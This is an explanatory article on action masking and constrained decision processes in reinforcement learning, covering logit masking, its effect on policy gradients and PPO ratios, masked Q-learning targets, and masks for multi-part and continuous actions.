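# Action Masking and Constrained Markov Decision Processes in Reinforcement Learning

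## What does it mean to restrict an agent's actions by state?

Action masking is a technique in reinforcement learning, where a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In each situation, a mask removes the actions the agent may not choose. Game-playing programs use masks to follow the rules, and controller designers use them to rule out dangerous actions. A related method, the constrained Markov decision process, allows every action but limits an expected cost.

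Both methods start from the Markov decision process (MDP), a mathematical model of sequential decisions with uncertain outcomes. An MDP consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $r$ for each step, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

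The ledge example, a problem with four states, illustrates this. A walker at Start wants to get Home. The road goes straight there and gives a reward of 1. The ledge path gives no reward and leads to Ledge, where the only action is to cross, and one crossing in ten ends in a fall.

| State | Action | Next state | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | road | Home | 1 | 1 |
| Start | ledge path | Ledge | 1 | 0 |
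| Ledge | cross | Home | 0.9 | 3 |
| Ledge | cross | Fall | 0.1 | 0 |

Home and Fall end the episode, which is one run of the problem from start to finish. Rewards are not discounted ($\gamma = 1$), so a reward counts the same whenever it arrives.

A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of choosing each action in each state. The return is the discounted sum of rewards over an episode, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, and the agent's task is to find a policy that maximizes the expected return $J$. A walker who takes the road always gets a return of 1, while one who takes the ledge path gets either 3 or 0.

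### Values, gradients and logits

Learning algorithms approach this task in two main ways. Value-based methods estimate $Q(s,a)$, the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards, and favour the action with the highest estimate. The best-known value-based method is Q-learning, which moves its estimate after every step towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$, the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action.

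Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's own parameters $\theta$. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, write the direction of adjustment as

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, G_t\Big],$$

where $G_t$ is the discounted reward from step $t$ onwards. In words: make each action the agent took more likely, in proportion to the return that followed it. Many of these methods estimate values as well, but mainly to steady the updates.

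In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, and with a finite list of actions the network usually produces one raw score per action, the logit $l_a$. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{l_a}}{\sum_{b} e^{l_b}}.$$

An exponential is always positive, so softmax gives every action on the list some probability, however low its logit. Suppose a network for the ledge example has three outputs, for "road", "ledge path" and "cross", and at Start its logits are 2, 1 and 0. The probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the walker tries to cross the ledge about one time in eleven, even though the ledge is not at Start.

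### One full list and a mask

The mathematical remedy is to let the action set depend on the state, with $A(s)$ denoting the actions available in $s$. Then $A(\text{Start})$ contains "road" and "ledge path", and $A(\text{Ledge})$ contains only "cross". Software tends instead to keep a single full action set, the fixed list or range of actions that the policy can output anywhere, and pair it with a mask, a function $m(s,a)$ equal to 1 if the agent may choose $a$ in $s$ and 0 if it may not. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (Stappert, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) connects the two notations by defining $A(s)$ as the set of actions for which the mask equals 1. With the actions ordered as "road", "ledge path" and "cross", the mask in the ledge example is (1, 1, 0) at Start and (0, 0, 1) at Ledge.

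The two descriptions carry the same information, but the second is more practical. Stappert and colleagues point out that a policy network has the same number of output neurons in every state. A game may offer five valid actions in one position and seven in another, so developers merge the actions from all positions into one list. Value-based learners that store their estimates in a table also use a single list. Gymnasium's *Taxi*, a standard practice problem in which a cab fetches and delivers a passenger on a small grid, has 500 states and six actions, and the usual table has an entry for driving north from every square, even where a wall blocks the way.

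Hardware is another reason to use a mask instead of a different action set for each state. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy, 2026) notes that in the classical theory, a varying action set only made the notation burdensome. It became an obstacle when the field moved to graphics processors, which get their speed from applying one operation to the whole table of state-action pairs at once. Rows of different lengths prevent this, but multiplying the table, entry by entry, by a second table of zeros and ones keeps its shape the same.

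JAX is a library that compiles numerical programs for such chips, and its guide to common pitfalls, *The Sharp Bits*, gives a simple example of the problem. In compiled code, the size of an array can't depend on the values in it. A function that drops the missing entries from a list and adds up the rest works in ordinary Python but raises an error when the programmer tries to compile it. The fix is to keep the list at full length and put zeros where the missing entries were. Masks for games also have a fixed length. In OpenSpiel, a library of games for research, the legal-action mask is a binary vector with one entry for each distinct action in the game.

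That total can be much larger than the number of actions available at a given step. OpenAI Five, the system that beat the world champions of the team video game Dota 2 in 2019, picked at each step one of at most 30 primary actions (move, attack, use a certain spell), along with one of 4 delays, one of 189 target units and one of 81 map offsets. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, multiply these to get $30 \times 4 \times 189 \times 81 = 1{,}837{,}080$ combinations. This figure is better read as a ceiling, though Huang and Ontañón quote it as the size of the game's full action set. In the games against the champions, an average of only 8.1 primary actions were available at a step, after simple filters ruled out, for example, spells that were still recharging or had no valid target nearby. With delays, targets and offsets included,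 the average was between 8,000 and 80,000 actions, depending on the hero, or about 0.4 to 4 per cent of the ceiling.

Masking accounts for only part of that gap. An action without a target ignores the unit and the offset, so many of the 1.8 million combinations produce the same move. The network also did not need 1.8 million outputs, because it chose the primary action and each parameter separately. Even so, the numbers are large compared with the valid moves per position that Berner and colleagues give for chess (around 35) and Go (around 250).

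### Impossible, unsafe, unhelpful

Designers set mask entries to zero for quite different reasons, which the mask does not record. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) describes masks as excluding actions that are "irrelevant, unavailable or unsafe", which covers the range of reasons well.

An impossible action is one that the rules or the physics exclude. For example, the walker at Start cannot cross, and a Dota 2 player cannot buy an item without enough gold. In *Vejde* (2025), a framework for problems made up of objects and relations between them, the mask removes combinations that pair an action with an object of the wrong type. Masking an impossible action takes nothing away from the agent unless the environment treats the attempt as a pause and pausing is sometimes useful. In that case, the designer should leave the agent some other way to wait.

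Unlike impossible actions, unsafe actions are ones the agent could take and might earn reward from, but the designer forbids them because of where they could lead. "Ledge path" at Start is the obvious candidate, since it is the only action that can lead to the reward of 3 or to Fall. Masking it rules out both outcomes. A safety mask can therefore lower the best return any policy can reach, and someone has to decide whether the added safety justifies the lower return. Designers can identify impossible actions from the rules, but identifying safe ones takes a different kind of knowledge. According to *Excluding the Irrelevant* (2024), work on safe action sets typically relies on the system's dynamics, a description of how states follow from actions, to check that an action avoids unsafe regions or satisfies a logical formula.

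Then there are actions that are possible and harmless but, in the designer's opinion, a waste of time. Stappert and colleagues give the case of a manufacturer who knows from experience that producing more than twice the last period's demand leaves unsold goods. The mask can cut off everything above that level. More generally, if a rule of thumb suggests the quantity $h(s)$, the mask can allow only quantities close to it:

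$$m(s,a) = 1 \ \text{ if } \ |h(s) - a| \le M, \quad \text{and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

The threshold $M$ sets how far the agent may deviate from the rule of thumb. At $M = 0$ the agent must follow the rule exactly, so it has nothing to learn. In states where one action is provably optimal, Stappert and colleagues also mask all the others.

This last kind of mask depends on the quality of the opinion behind it. If the best quantity lies outside the band, the agent never tries it and so never learns that it is best, and Stappert and colleagues report that masks built on poor heuristics can hurt performance. A year before their paper, *Excluding the Irrelevant* had sorted the existing work on discrete actions by purpose, with one group of papers removing actions that are irrelevant to the task and another keeping only safe ones. Stappert and colleagues' statement that, to their knowledge,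 masks had until then served only to exclude invalid actions therefore seems too strong. Some of the disagreement may be over the word "invalid", which authors use for anything from an illegal chess move to a pointless one.

### When the agent picks a disallowed action anyway

A mask specifies which actions the agent may choose. It does not by itself determine how the environment, the program that simulates the world, responds to a disallowed action. That response matters when a developer trains without the mask or relies on a penalty, a negative reward for a disallowed action that remains selectable, because disallowed actions can then reach the environment.

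The mildest way for an environment to handle an invalid action is to ignore it. In Dota 2, for example, an attempt with an invalid target has no effect. However, *Vejde* notes that the agent then has to explore a potentially large number of combinations that will never be viable. The ledge example has no discount, per-step penalty or time limit, so a walker can attempt "cross" at Start a hundred times and still get the same return. A discount factor below 1 or a small penalty per step would discourage this. PettingZoo's *Tutorial* on masking, part of a library of multi-agent environments, calls a mask the more natural way to handle invalid actions, and its example is a pawn that has already reached the far edge of the board.

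Penalizing invalid actions lets the agent learn to avoid them. Stappert and colleagues report that a common approach in operations research is to return the same state with a large negative reward. This generally works in the end, but the policy keeps making invalid moves while it learns, and training takes longer. In the taxi problem, driving into a wall leaves the cab where it is and gives a reward of −1, the same as any ordinary move, while an illegal pickup or drop-off gives −10. Delivering the passenger gives +20. Gymnasium's mask for the problem excludes both kinds of invalid action, since it records only whether an action will change the state. An agent that learns from the rewards alone is strongly discouraged from illegal pickups and drop-offs but hardly at all from hitting walls, whereas an agent with the mask avoids both from the first step. In Gymnasium's *Action Masking in the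 Taxi Environment*, a Q-learning agent uses the mask when it chooses an action at random, when it chooses the action it estimates is best, and when it looks up the value of the next state.

The environment can also respond more harshly, by ending the episode. In PettingZoo's *Classic* collection of board and card games, a player who makes an illegal move receives the reward for losing, usually −1, and the game stops. The other players receive 0, so they are not credited with a win. Most of the library's turn-based environments include a ready-made PettingZoo wrapper that does this.

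Reboul and colleagues turn this harsher treatment into a definition. Their "masked MDP" adds one extra state, $s_\dagger$, which they name the cemetery. The new rewards and transitions are the old ones multiplied by the mask:

$$r_m(s,a) = m(s,a)\, r(s,a), \qquad P_m(s' \mid s,a) = m(s,a)\, P(s' \mid s,a),$$

and whatever probability is then missing goes to $s_\dagger$. For an allowed action nothing changes. A disallowed one pays zero and sends the agent to the cemetery with certainty. That state is absorbing, meaning that every action there leads back to it, and it pays zero for the rest of the episode. Reboul and colleagues use the construction to study agents that must discover the mask as they go.

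Zero is a punishment here only because the definition also assumes that all rewards lie between 0 and 1, so nothing can be worse than the cemetery. The same rule would backfire in the taxi example, where an episode can last 200 steps at −1 each. An agent early in training that never finds the passenger would get −200, so it would do better to take an illegal action that ends the episode at zero. The ledge example avoids this problem because none of its rewards is negative (dividing them all by 3 brings them into the required range without changing which policy is best). However, "Cross" at Start would give zero and end the walk, just as a fall does, so the return alone cannot distinguish an illegal action from a fall.

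Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a different version in *VAM*, where they train language models to play chess. An action outside the mask also ends the episode, but it brings a fixed penalty instead of zero reward. They include the mask in the state, so the same chess position with two different lists of permitted moves counts as two states. A finite penalty only discourages disallowed actions. As the penalty grows without limit, the optimal policy gives these actions zero probability, which Zhang and colleagues describe as recovering a hard mask.

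The limit describes the optimal policy, though, and for that policy a modest penalty is often enough. In the ledge example, every permitted route returns at least 0, so any penalty above zero makes "cross" the worse choice at Start. During training, however, softmax keeps some probability on every action in the list, so the agent will occasionally choose a disallowed action and receive the penalty, however large it is. Hard masking sets that probability to zero before the agent samples an action, so the environment never receives a disallowed one.

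## How is a mask applied when the actions form a finite list?

To mask a finite list of actions, the program computes every logit as usual, then replaces the logit of each disallowed action with a large negative number $M$. Huang and Ontañón give $M = -10^8$ as an example. The program then applies softmax and samples an action. It uses the same masked probabilities when it later updates the network.

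In the ledge example, the logits at Start were 2, 1 and 0 for "road", "ledge path" and "cross". The mask there is (1, 1, 0), so the program replaces the logit for "cross" with $-10^8$, and softmax returns probabilities of about 0.73, 0.27 and 0. The exponential of $-10^8$ is so small that a computer rounds it to exactly zero, so the walker never tries to cross at Start. "Road" is still about 2.7 times as likely as "ledge path", as it was before masking.

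Multiplying the logits by the mask would not work, because an action with a logit of 0 can still be chosen (the exponential of 0 is 1). "Cross" already had a logit of 0 at Start, so multiplication would leave its probability at 9 per cent.

Some software uses minus infinity for $M$. PyTorch's *MaskedCategorical*, a ready-made masked distribution, does so by default. It also accepts probabilities instead of logits, in which case it sets the disallowed ones to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Use of Invalid Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that both routes lead to the same masked policy $\pi'$:

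$$\pi'(a \mid s) = \frac{m(s,a)\, e^{l_a}}{\sum_b m(s,b)\, e^{l_b}} = \frac{m(s,a)\, \pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_b m(s,b)\, \pi(b \mid s)}.$$

The two fractions are equal because the denominator of the original softmax cancels. Both are defined only if every state has at least one allowed action, so Hou and colleagues suggest adding a do-nothing action to any state that might otherwise have none.

### What the mask does to the gradient

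Huang and Ontañón work through a case with one decision and four actions, $a_0$ to $a_3$. Every action earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. All four logits equal 1, so each action has probability 0.25. If the agent picks $a_0$, the policy gradient uses the derivative of $\log \pi(a_0)$ with respect to each logit, which is $1 - \pi(a_0)$ for the chosen action and $-\pi(a_i)$ for the others. The table gives the numbers without a mask and with $a_2$ masked.

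| | $a_0$ | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | $a_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, no mask | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Gradient, no mask | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Probability, $a_2$ masked | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Gradient, $a_2$ masked | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

Masking therefore rescales the probabilities and also sets the gradient for the logit of $a_2$ to zero, because softmax receives the constant $M$ instead of that logit. In this example the logits are the parameters, so the logit of $a_2$ doesn't change. In a real network the logits share most of their weights, so updates for the other actions will usually change it too.

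It isn't obvious that the masked gradient is a legitimate one, since the mask comes from outside the network. Huang and Ontañón's proof is short. The policy gradient theorem, the source of the formula in the previous section, requires the action probabilities to be differentiable in the parameters $\theta$. In any given state, the mask either leaves a logit unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, and so is softmax. The theorem therefore applies to the masked policy, with $\pi'$ in place of $\pi$ throughout:

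$$\nabla_\theta J(\pi'_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi'_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, G_t\Big].$$

The argument assumes that the mask depends on the state and not on $\theta$.

This result holds for any such mask, good or bad. A mask that allowed only the ledge path at Start would satisfy it as well as one that allowed only the road, so the result implies nothing about safety. It also does not imply that an agent learns faster with a mask than without one. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*. They note that existing theory showed the gradient is correct but did not explain why training without a mask goes wrong.

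*Reinforcement Learning When All Actions are Not Always Available* (Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues, 2019) adds a convergence guarantee for problems where the available actions vary at random from one visit to the next. If the policy is smooth in its parameters and the learning rate shrinks on a suitable schedule, the gradient goes to zero with probability 1. The policy then settles where small changes no longer improve it, but it may still be far from the best policy.

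### Sampling with the mask but updating without it

A programmer can easily apply the mask when the agent acts and forget it in the update. Huang and Ontañón call this "naive" masking. In the four-action case, the agent samples from the masked probabilities, but the update uses the unmasked gradient, [0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25]. That update lowers the logit of $a_2$, an action the agent never tried.

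Most policy-gradient programs replace the return with the advantage $\hat{A}$, an estimate of how much better the chosen action was than the policy's average in that state. If the advantage is −1, all the signs flip, and the naive update raises the logit of $a_2$ instead of lowering it.

In the ledge example, "cross" is the only action allowed at Ledge, so its masked probability is 1 whatever the network computes, and the masked gradient is zero. A naive update would make "cross" more likely after a safe crossing and less likely after a fall, even though the walker had no choice.

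In proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method, inconsistent masking can stop the agent from learning from some of its experience. PPO reuses each batch of experience for several updates. When the agent acts, the program stores the probability of the chosen action. At each update it recomputes that probability with the current network and divides it by the stored one to get a ratio $\rho$. The objective for a single sample is

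$$\min\big(\rho \hat{A},\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, \hat{A}\big),$$

where "clip" limits $\rho$ to the given range. This removes the incentive to move the policy too far on the strength of one batch. The usual $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, the value that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives as standard, so the range runs from 0.8 to 1.2.

If the program stores the masked probability, 1/3, but recomputes the unmasked one, 1/4, the ratio is 0.75 before the network has been updated at all. For a sample with an advantage of −1, the two terms are −0.75 and −0.8. The minimum is −0.8, a constant, so its gradient is zero and the agent learns nothing from an action that turned out badly. With an advantage of +1, the minimum is 0.75, which still depends on the network, so the agent does learn from an action that turned out well. The reverse mistake, storing 1/4 and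 recomputing 1/3, gives a ratio of 1.33, and the agent then learns only from actions that turned out badly.

The formula for $\pi'$ shows how far off the ratio will be. Dividing the unmasked probability of an allowed action by its masked probability gives

$$\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi'(a \mid s)} = \sum_b m(s,b)\, \pi(b \mid s),$$

the total probability that the unmasked network gives to allowed actions. At Start in the ledge example this is 0.91, close enough to 1 to go unnoticed. Any state where the network gives more than 20 per cent to disallowed actions starts outside the clip range. Large games can be far worse. Huang and Ontañón tested their agents on μRTS, a small real-time strategy game. On a map of 24 by 24 squares, the agent first selects one of 576 squares, of which usually only two hold a unit it can command. An untrained network that spreads its probability evenly would start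 with a ratio of about 0.003.

The remedy is to store the mask with each sample and reapply it whenever the program recomputes the probability. The same problem occurs in training language models. During training, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) uses top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely next tokens (words or pieces of words) up to a set share of the total probability. The developers report that updating with the full list of tokens destabilizes training, so they save the list of tokens kept at each step and apply it to the current model during the update.

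### Is the naive gradient wrong?

Hou and colleagues argue that naive masking is legitimate. They derive the exact difference between the two gradients:

$$g_{\text{mask}} - g_{\text{naive}} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_t \frac{\hat{A}_t}{I(s_t)} \sum_{a:\, m(s_t,a)=0} \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t)\Big],$$

where $I(s)$ is the total unmasked probability of the allowed actions, the same quantity as the starting ratio above. In the four-action case $I$ is 0.75, and the formula gives a difference of 0.25 for $a_2$ and about −0.08 for each of the others, which matches the table. Hou and colleagues interpret the naive gradient as serving a composite objective: it raises the return of the masked policy while lowering the probability of disallowed actions in the unmasked one. They conclude that programmers can use it without causing instability.

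The algebra is right, but "composite objective" is a loose description. The weight on the second goal is $\hat{A}_t / I(s_t)$, which varies from sample to sample and is negative whenever the advantage is. For those samples, the naive update raises the probability of disallowed actions. Hou and colleagues take the gradient with the weight held constant and then substitute the varying one, so the result is not the gradient of any single fixed objective. If the advantages are exact, they average to zero over the masked policy's choices in each state, and so does the extra term, because its other factors depend only on the state. The naive gradient is then the masked gradient plus noise. It is valid on average, but it does not reliably teach the agent to avoid disallowed actions.

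Experimental results conflict on whether standard or naive masking works better. Huang and Ontañón found that the policy changed far more from one update to the next under naive masking. *Gym-μRTS* (2021), a later paper by the same two researchers and others, found standard masking superior in the full game. Hou and colleagues, who trained agents only to gather resources, got their best result on the largest map with naive masking. Part of the conflict may come from the code, because a PPO program can combine masked and unmasked probabilities in several ways, three of which Hou and colleagues compare. The ratios below are for the four-action case before any learning.

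| Recomputed probability | Stored probability | Starting ratio | Policy it is meant to improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| masked | masked | 1 | masked |
| unmasked | unmasked | 1 | both |
| unmasked | masked | 0.75 | unmasked |

Their "naive" version is the one in the middle row, so it avoids the ratio problem. They deliberately use the combination in the bottom row, which was a bug in the PPO example above, to train a policy that can later run without its mask. They justify this by importance sampling, which reweights samples from one policy to estimate averages under another, and describe the gradient before clipping as unbiased. Reweighting can correct for actions the agent tried too often or too rarely, but not for actions it never tried. With plain returns instead of advantages, disallowed actions would in effect count as earning zero, so the unmasked policy would learn to avoid them only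 where the allowed actions earn more than zero.

If an agent will always have its mask, using masked probabilities in both the numerator and denominator of the ratio is safer, because the proof covers this method and the ratio starts at 1.

### Entropy over the allowed actions

Many policy-gradient programs add an entropy bonus to the objective to keep the agent exploring. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability. With a mask, the program should compute it from the masked probabilities, over allowed actions only:

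$$H(\pi'(\cdot \mid s)) = -\sum_{a:\, m(s,a)=1} \pi'(a \mid s) \log \pi'(a \mid s).$$

Computing the entropy over the full list would reward the network for variety that the agent can't use. Suppose the logits in the four-action case are 10, 0, 10 and 0, with $a_2$ still masked. The unmasked probabilities are close to 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 0, and their entropy is about 0.69, half of the maximum for four actions. But the agent picks $a_0$ more than 99.9 per cent of the time, so the network would receive an exploration bonus even though the agent barely explores. Hou and colleagues use the masked policy's entropy in all three of their algorithms, including those that update with unmasked probabilities.

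The maximum bonus in a state with $n$ allowed actions is $\log n$, so the bonus is zero when only one action is allowed. If $M$ is minus infinity, a masked action contributes zero times minus infinity to the sum. Computers evaluate this as "not a number", and a single such value makes the whole update invalid. The code has to skip those entries or set them to zero.

### Where the mask goes in Q-learning

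A Q-learning program needs the mask in the three places where Gymnasium's taxi agent uses it: the random choice, the choice of the highest-valued action and the update. In the update, the target that the estimate moves towards takes its maximum over the next state's allowed actions only:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a':\, m(s',a')=1} Q(s', a').$$

Implementations usually set the values of disallowed actions to minus infinity before taking the maximum. Setting them to zero fails when the allowed actions all have negative values, because the maximum would then select a disallowed action. This happens often in the taxi problem, where each ordinary move gives a reward of −1.

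The mask in the target is the easiest of the three to forget, since the agent never takes a disallowed action either way. Suppose a step earns no reward, the discount factor is 0.9, and the best allowed action in the next state has a value of 1. A disallowed action there has an untrained value of 5. The correct target is $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$, but without the mask it is $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$. An agent without any mask would eventually try the action and correct the estimate, but an agent whose choices are masked never tries it, so in a table of values the 5 is never corrected. The error also spreads to earlier steps. If the previous step also earns no reward and leads to a state where this step's action is the only one, its target becomes 4.05 instead of 0.81.

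Leaving the mask out of the update can make the agent choose a worse route even when all its estimates are accurate. *Deep Constrained Q-learning* (Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues, 2020), a paper on automated driving, shows this with a small branching problem. The agent first chooses between a route that returns 2 and a route that leads to a fork, where an unsafe branch returns 3 and a safe one returns 1. Ordinary Q-learning takes the unsafe branch. If the program masks only the agent's final choices, the agent still goes to the fork because the update values it at 3, but the mask blocks the unsafe branch and the agent gets 1. If the program also applies the mask in the update, the fork's value is 1, so the agent takes the route that returns 2.

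The same problem arises when the set of available actions varies at random. *Planning and Learning with Stochastic Action Sets* (Boutilier, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which an agent can earn 0.5 by staying where it is or 0.5 by moving to a second state. In the second state, an action worth 1 is available with probability $p$, and otherwise the agent returns with nothing. An agent that plans as if the better action were always available keeps moving and averages $(0.5 + p)/2$ per step. When $p$ is below 0.5, it would earn more by staying in the first state.

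Computing a masked target requires the mask of the next state, so a program that learns from stored steps needs a way to get that mask later. Deep Q-networks (DQN), the neural-network version of Q-learning, learn this way. If the state determines the mask, the program can recompute it from the stored next state, as Kalweit and colleagues do. If other things affect which actions are available, such as an advertiser running out of budget, the program has to store the available actions with each step, as Boutilier and colleagues' method requires.

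For value tables, they also prove that masked Q-learning converges to the optimal values with probability 1. The proof assumes that rewards are bounded and that the agent keeps trying every available action in every state. The learning rates for each state and action must add up to infinity while their squares have a finite sum, so they have to shrink, but not too quickly. Proofs of this kind typically rest on a contraction, an operation that brings any two sets of estimates closer together. Masking preserves this property, because taking the maximum over fewer actions cannot increase the largest gap between two tables:

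$$\Big|\max_{a \in A(s)} Q_1(s,a) - \max_{a \in A(s)} Q_2(s,a)\Big| \le \max_{a \in A(s)} \big|Q_1(s,a) - Q_2(s,a)\big|.$$

The discount factor then shrinks the gap further.

Zabounidis and colleagues cite a different paper, *Strategy Masking* (Keane, Keyser and Kedziora, 2025), for convergence under masking. Its convergence proof is also a contraction argument, but its mask is a list of weights on separate components of the reward, such as winning and lying in the bluffing card game Coup. A weight of zero on lying removes its reward from the agent's decisions, but the agent can still lie. The theorem therefore does not cover masks on actions, unlike the one by Boutilier and colleagues.

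Neither theorem extends to neural networks. Chandak and colleagues construct an example in which the mask itself makes Q-learning diverge. It has two states, and the estimated value of going right is $\theta_2$ in the left state and $2\theta_2$ in the right one. All rewards are zero, there is no discounting, and $\theta_2$ starts at −5. Training repeatedly replays one step from left to right, after which only "right" is available. The target is therefore always twice the current estimate, and $\theta_2$ falls without limit. Without the mask, the target would use the other action, whose value in the right state is −4, and $\theta_2$ would settle there, which is finite but still wrong because the correct value is 0. Replaying a single step forever is artificial, and Boutilier and colleagues report using masked targets with DQN successfully at commercial scale in advertising and recommendations.

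### Actions made of several choices

An action in μRTS, like one in Dota 2, combines several choices. In Huang and Ontañón's version it has eight components, which allow more than three billion combinations on the 24-by-24 map. Their network gives each component its own logits and softmax, for a total of 1,188 outputs. The probability of the whole action is the product of the component probabilities.

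Giving each component of an action its own mask is simple but can let disallowed combinations through. Suppose an action consists of a choice between $a_1$ and $a_2$ and another between $b_1$ and $b_2$, and only the pairs $(a_1, b_1)$ and $(a_2, b_2)$ are allowed. Both masks have to be (1, 1), because removing any of the four values would also remove an allowed pair. The masks then admit all four pairs, and a network with equal logits picks a disallowed one half the time.

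The solution is to choose the components in sequence and let each mask depend on the earlier choices. The agent first picks $a_1$ or $a_2$. If it picks $a_1$, the mask for the next component is (1, 0), and if it picks $a_2$, the mask is (0, 1). The probability of the pair becomes

$$\pi'(a, b \mid s) = \pi'(a \mid s)\, \pi'(b \mid a, s),$$

which is zero for both disallowed pairs. Bamford and Ovalle (2021), in *Generalising Discrete Action Spaces with Conditional Action Trees*, extend this to any number of components. The environment supplies a tree of the actions that are possible in the current state, and each branching point holds the mask for the next component. A value belongs in a mask only if at least one allowed action continues from it, since the agent would otherwise reach a point with nothing left to choose.

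Conditioning only the masks on the earlier choice is enough to rule out disallowed combinations, but it limits which policies the agent can learn. Suppose all four pairs were allowed and the best policy was to pick $(a_1, b_1)$ half the time and $(a_2, b_2)$ the other half. The network can't represent that policy unless it also uses the earlier choice as an input when computing the logits for $b_1$ and $b_2$.

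The update must use the same masks that were used to choose the action, so the program stores the mask for every component. Bamford and Ovalle apply these masks again when they compute a separate ratio for each component. Some components may have no effect on a given action, such as the harvest direction when the command is to move. If the mask leaves only a placeholder value for such a component, that value has a probability of 1 and the component adds nothing to the gradient.

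## What if actions are continuous, or are corrected after the agent chooses?

Replacing logits works only if the policy has one logit per action. A motor torque or a steering angle can take any value in a range, so the network usually outputs the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of a normal distribution, and the program samples the action from it. The mask $m(s,a)$ is still well defined, but there are no per-action logits to replace.

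Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, divide the ways of enforcing an allowed set into masking, replacement and projection, for discrete and continuous actions alike. Masking restricts the choice itself, so the agent draws only from the allowed set $A(s)$. Replacement and projection are both corrections after the choice: the policy proposes any action $a$, and the program changes a disallowed one before executing it. Replacement executes

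$$a_{\text{exec}} = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } m(s,a)=1 \\ \psi(s) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\psi(s)$ is either a random draw from the allowed set or the output of a failsafe controller, a backup program that supplies one safe action in every state. Projection executes the allowed action nearest to the proposal:

$$a_{\text{exec}} = \arg\min_{b:\, m(s,b)=1} \|a-b\|.$$

Masking needs the most information, because the program must have the whole set of allowed actions before the agent chooses. If a failsafe controller replaces unsafe actions instead, the program only has to check the action the agent proposes and have one safe alternative.

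The same policy behaves very differently under each method. Suppose a command can range from −1 to 1, the mask currently allows −0.4 to 0.4, and the policy's proposals have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The mask disallows about 84 per cent of the proposals because they are above 0.4. The last two rows of the table show forms of masking explained below.

| Method | Executed actions |
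|---|---|
| Projection | 84% exactly 0.4, the rest a little below |
| Replacement, random draw | 84% spread evenly from −0.4 to 0.4, the rest a little below 0.4 |
| Replacement, failsafe action 0 | 84% exactly 0, the rest a little below 0.4 |
| Masking by rescaling | a bell curve around 0.2 with standard deviation 0.04 |
| Masking by truncation | all below 0.4, with an average of about 0.35 |

Under projection, the agent repeatedly tries actions on the boundary of the allowed set and rarely tries those in the interior. In practice, Krasowski and colleagues found that a small numerical error can put a boundary action outside the allowed set, and that a few projected actions in a row often left a very small allowed set for the next step. With random replacement, by contrast, the agent explores the allowed set more evenly the more often the policy proposes disallowed actions.

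### Masks for continuous actions

The simplest continuous mask stretches or shrinks the full range to fit the allowed one. If both are boxes, with a lower and an upper limit in each dimension, Krasowski and colleagues compute

$$a' = (a - \min A)\,\frac{\max A(s) - \min A(s)}{\max A - \min A} + \min A(s).$$

In the example, rescaling turns a proposal of 0.5 into $1.5 \times 0.8/2 - 0.4 = 0.2$. The method's definition requires the two boxes to have the same centre, although the arithmetic also works when they don't. Rescaling also changes proposals that were already allowed (0.3 becomes 0.12), so the same network output produces different commands in different states.

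Boxes fit badly when the limit on one action depends on another. *Excluding the Irrelevant* uses a simplified quadrotor, a drone that moves in a vertical plane. The sum of its two thrusts lifts it and the difference turns it, so the safe combinations form a slanted shape. The researchers often could not find a usable box inside that shape. The paper therefore introduces three masks for convex sets, which contain the straight line between any two of their points.

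The ray mask moves each action along a line from the centre $c$ of the allowed set:

$$a' = c + \frac{\lambda_{A(s)}(a)}{\lambda_{A}(a)}\,(a-c).$$

The two $\lambda$s are the distances from $c$, in the direction of $a$, to the edge of the allowed set and to the edge of the full action set. An action halfway from $c$ to the edge of the full set is moved to the point halfway to the edge of the allowed set. The program must compute the centre $c$ and both edges, but the learning update stays the same. The mapping does not depend on the policy's parameters, so $\nabla_\theta \log \pi'(a' \mid s) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s)$.

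In one dimension, the ray mask is equivalent to rescaling the full range to the allowed range. In two dimensions, they are equivalent only if the allowed box has the same proportions as the full one, though *Excluding the Irrelevant* treats them as equivalent whenever the allowed set is a box. For example, if the full range is −1 to 1 in both dimensions and the mask limits the second to between −0.1 and 0.1, rescaling turns (0.5, 0.5) into (0.5, 0.05), while the ray mask turns it into (0.05, 0.05).

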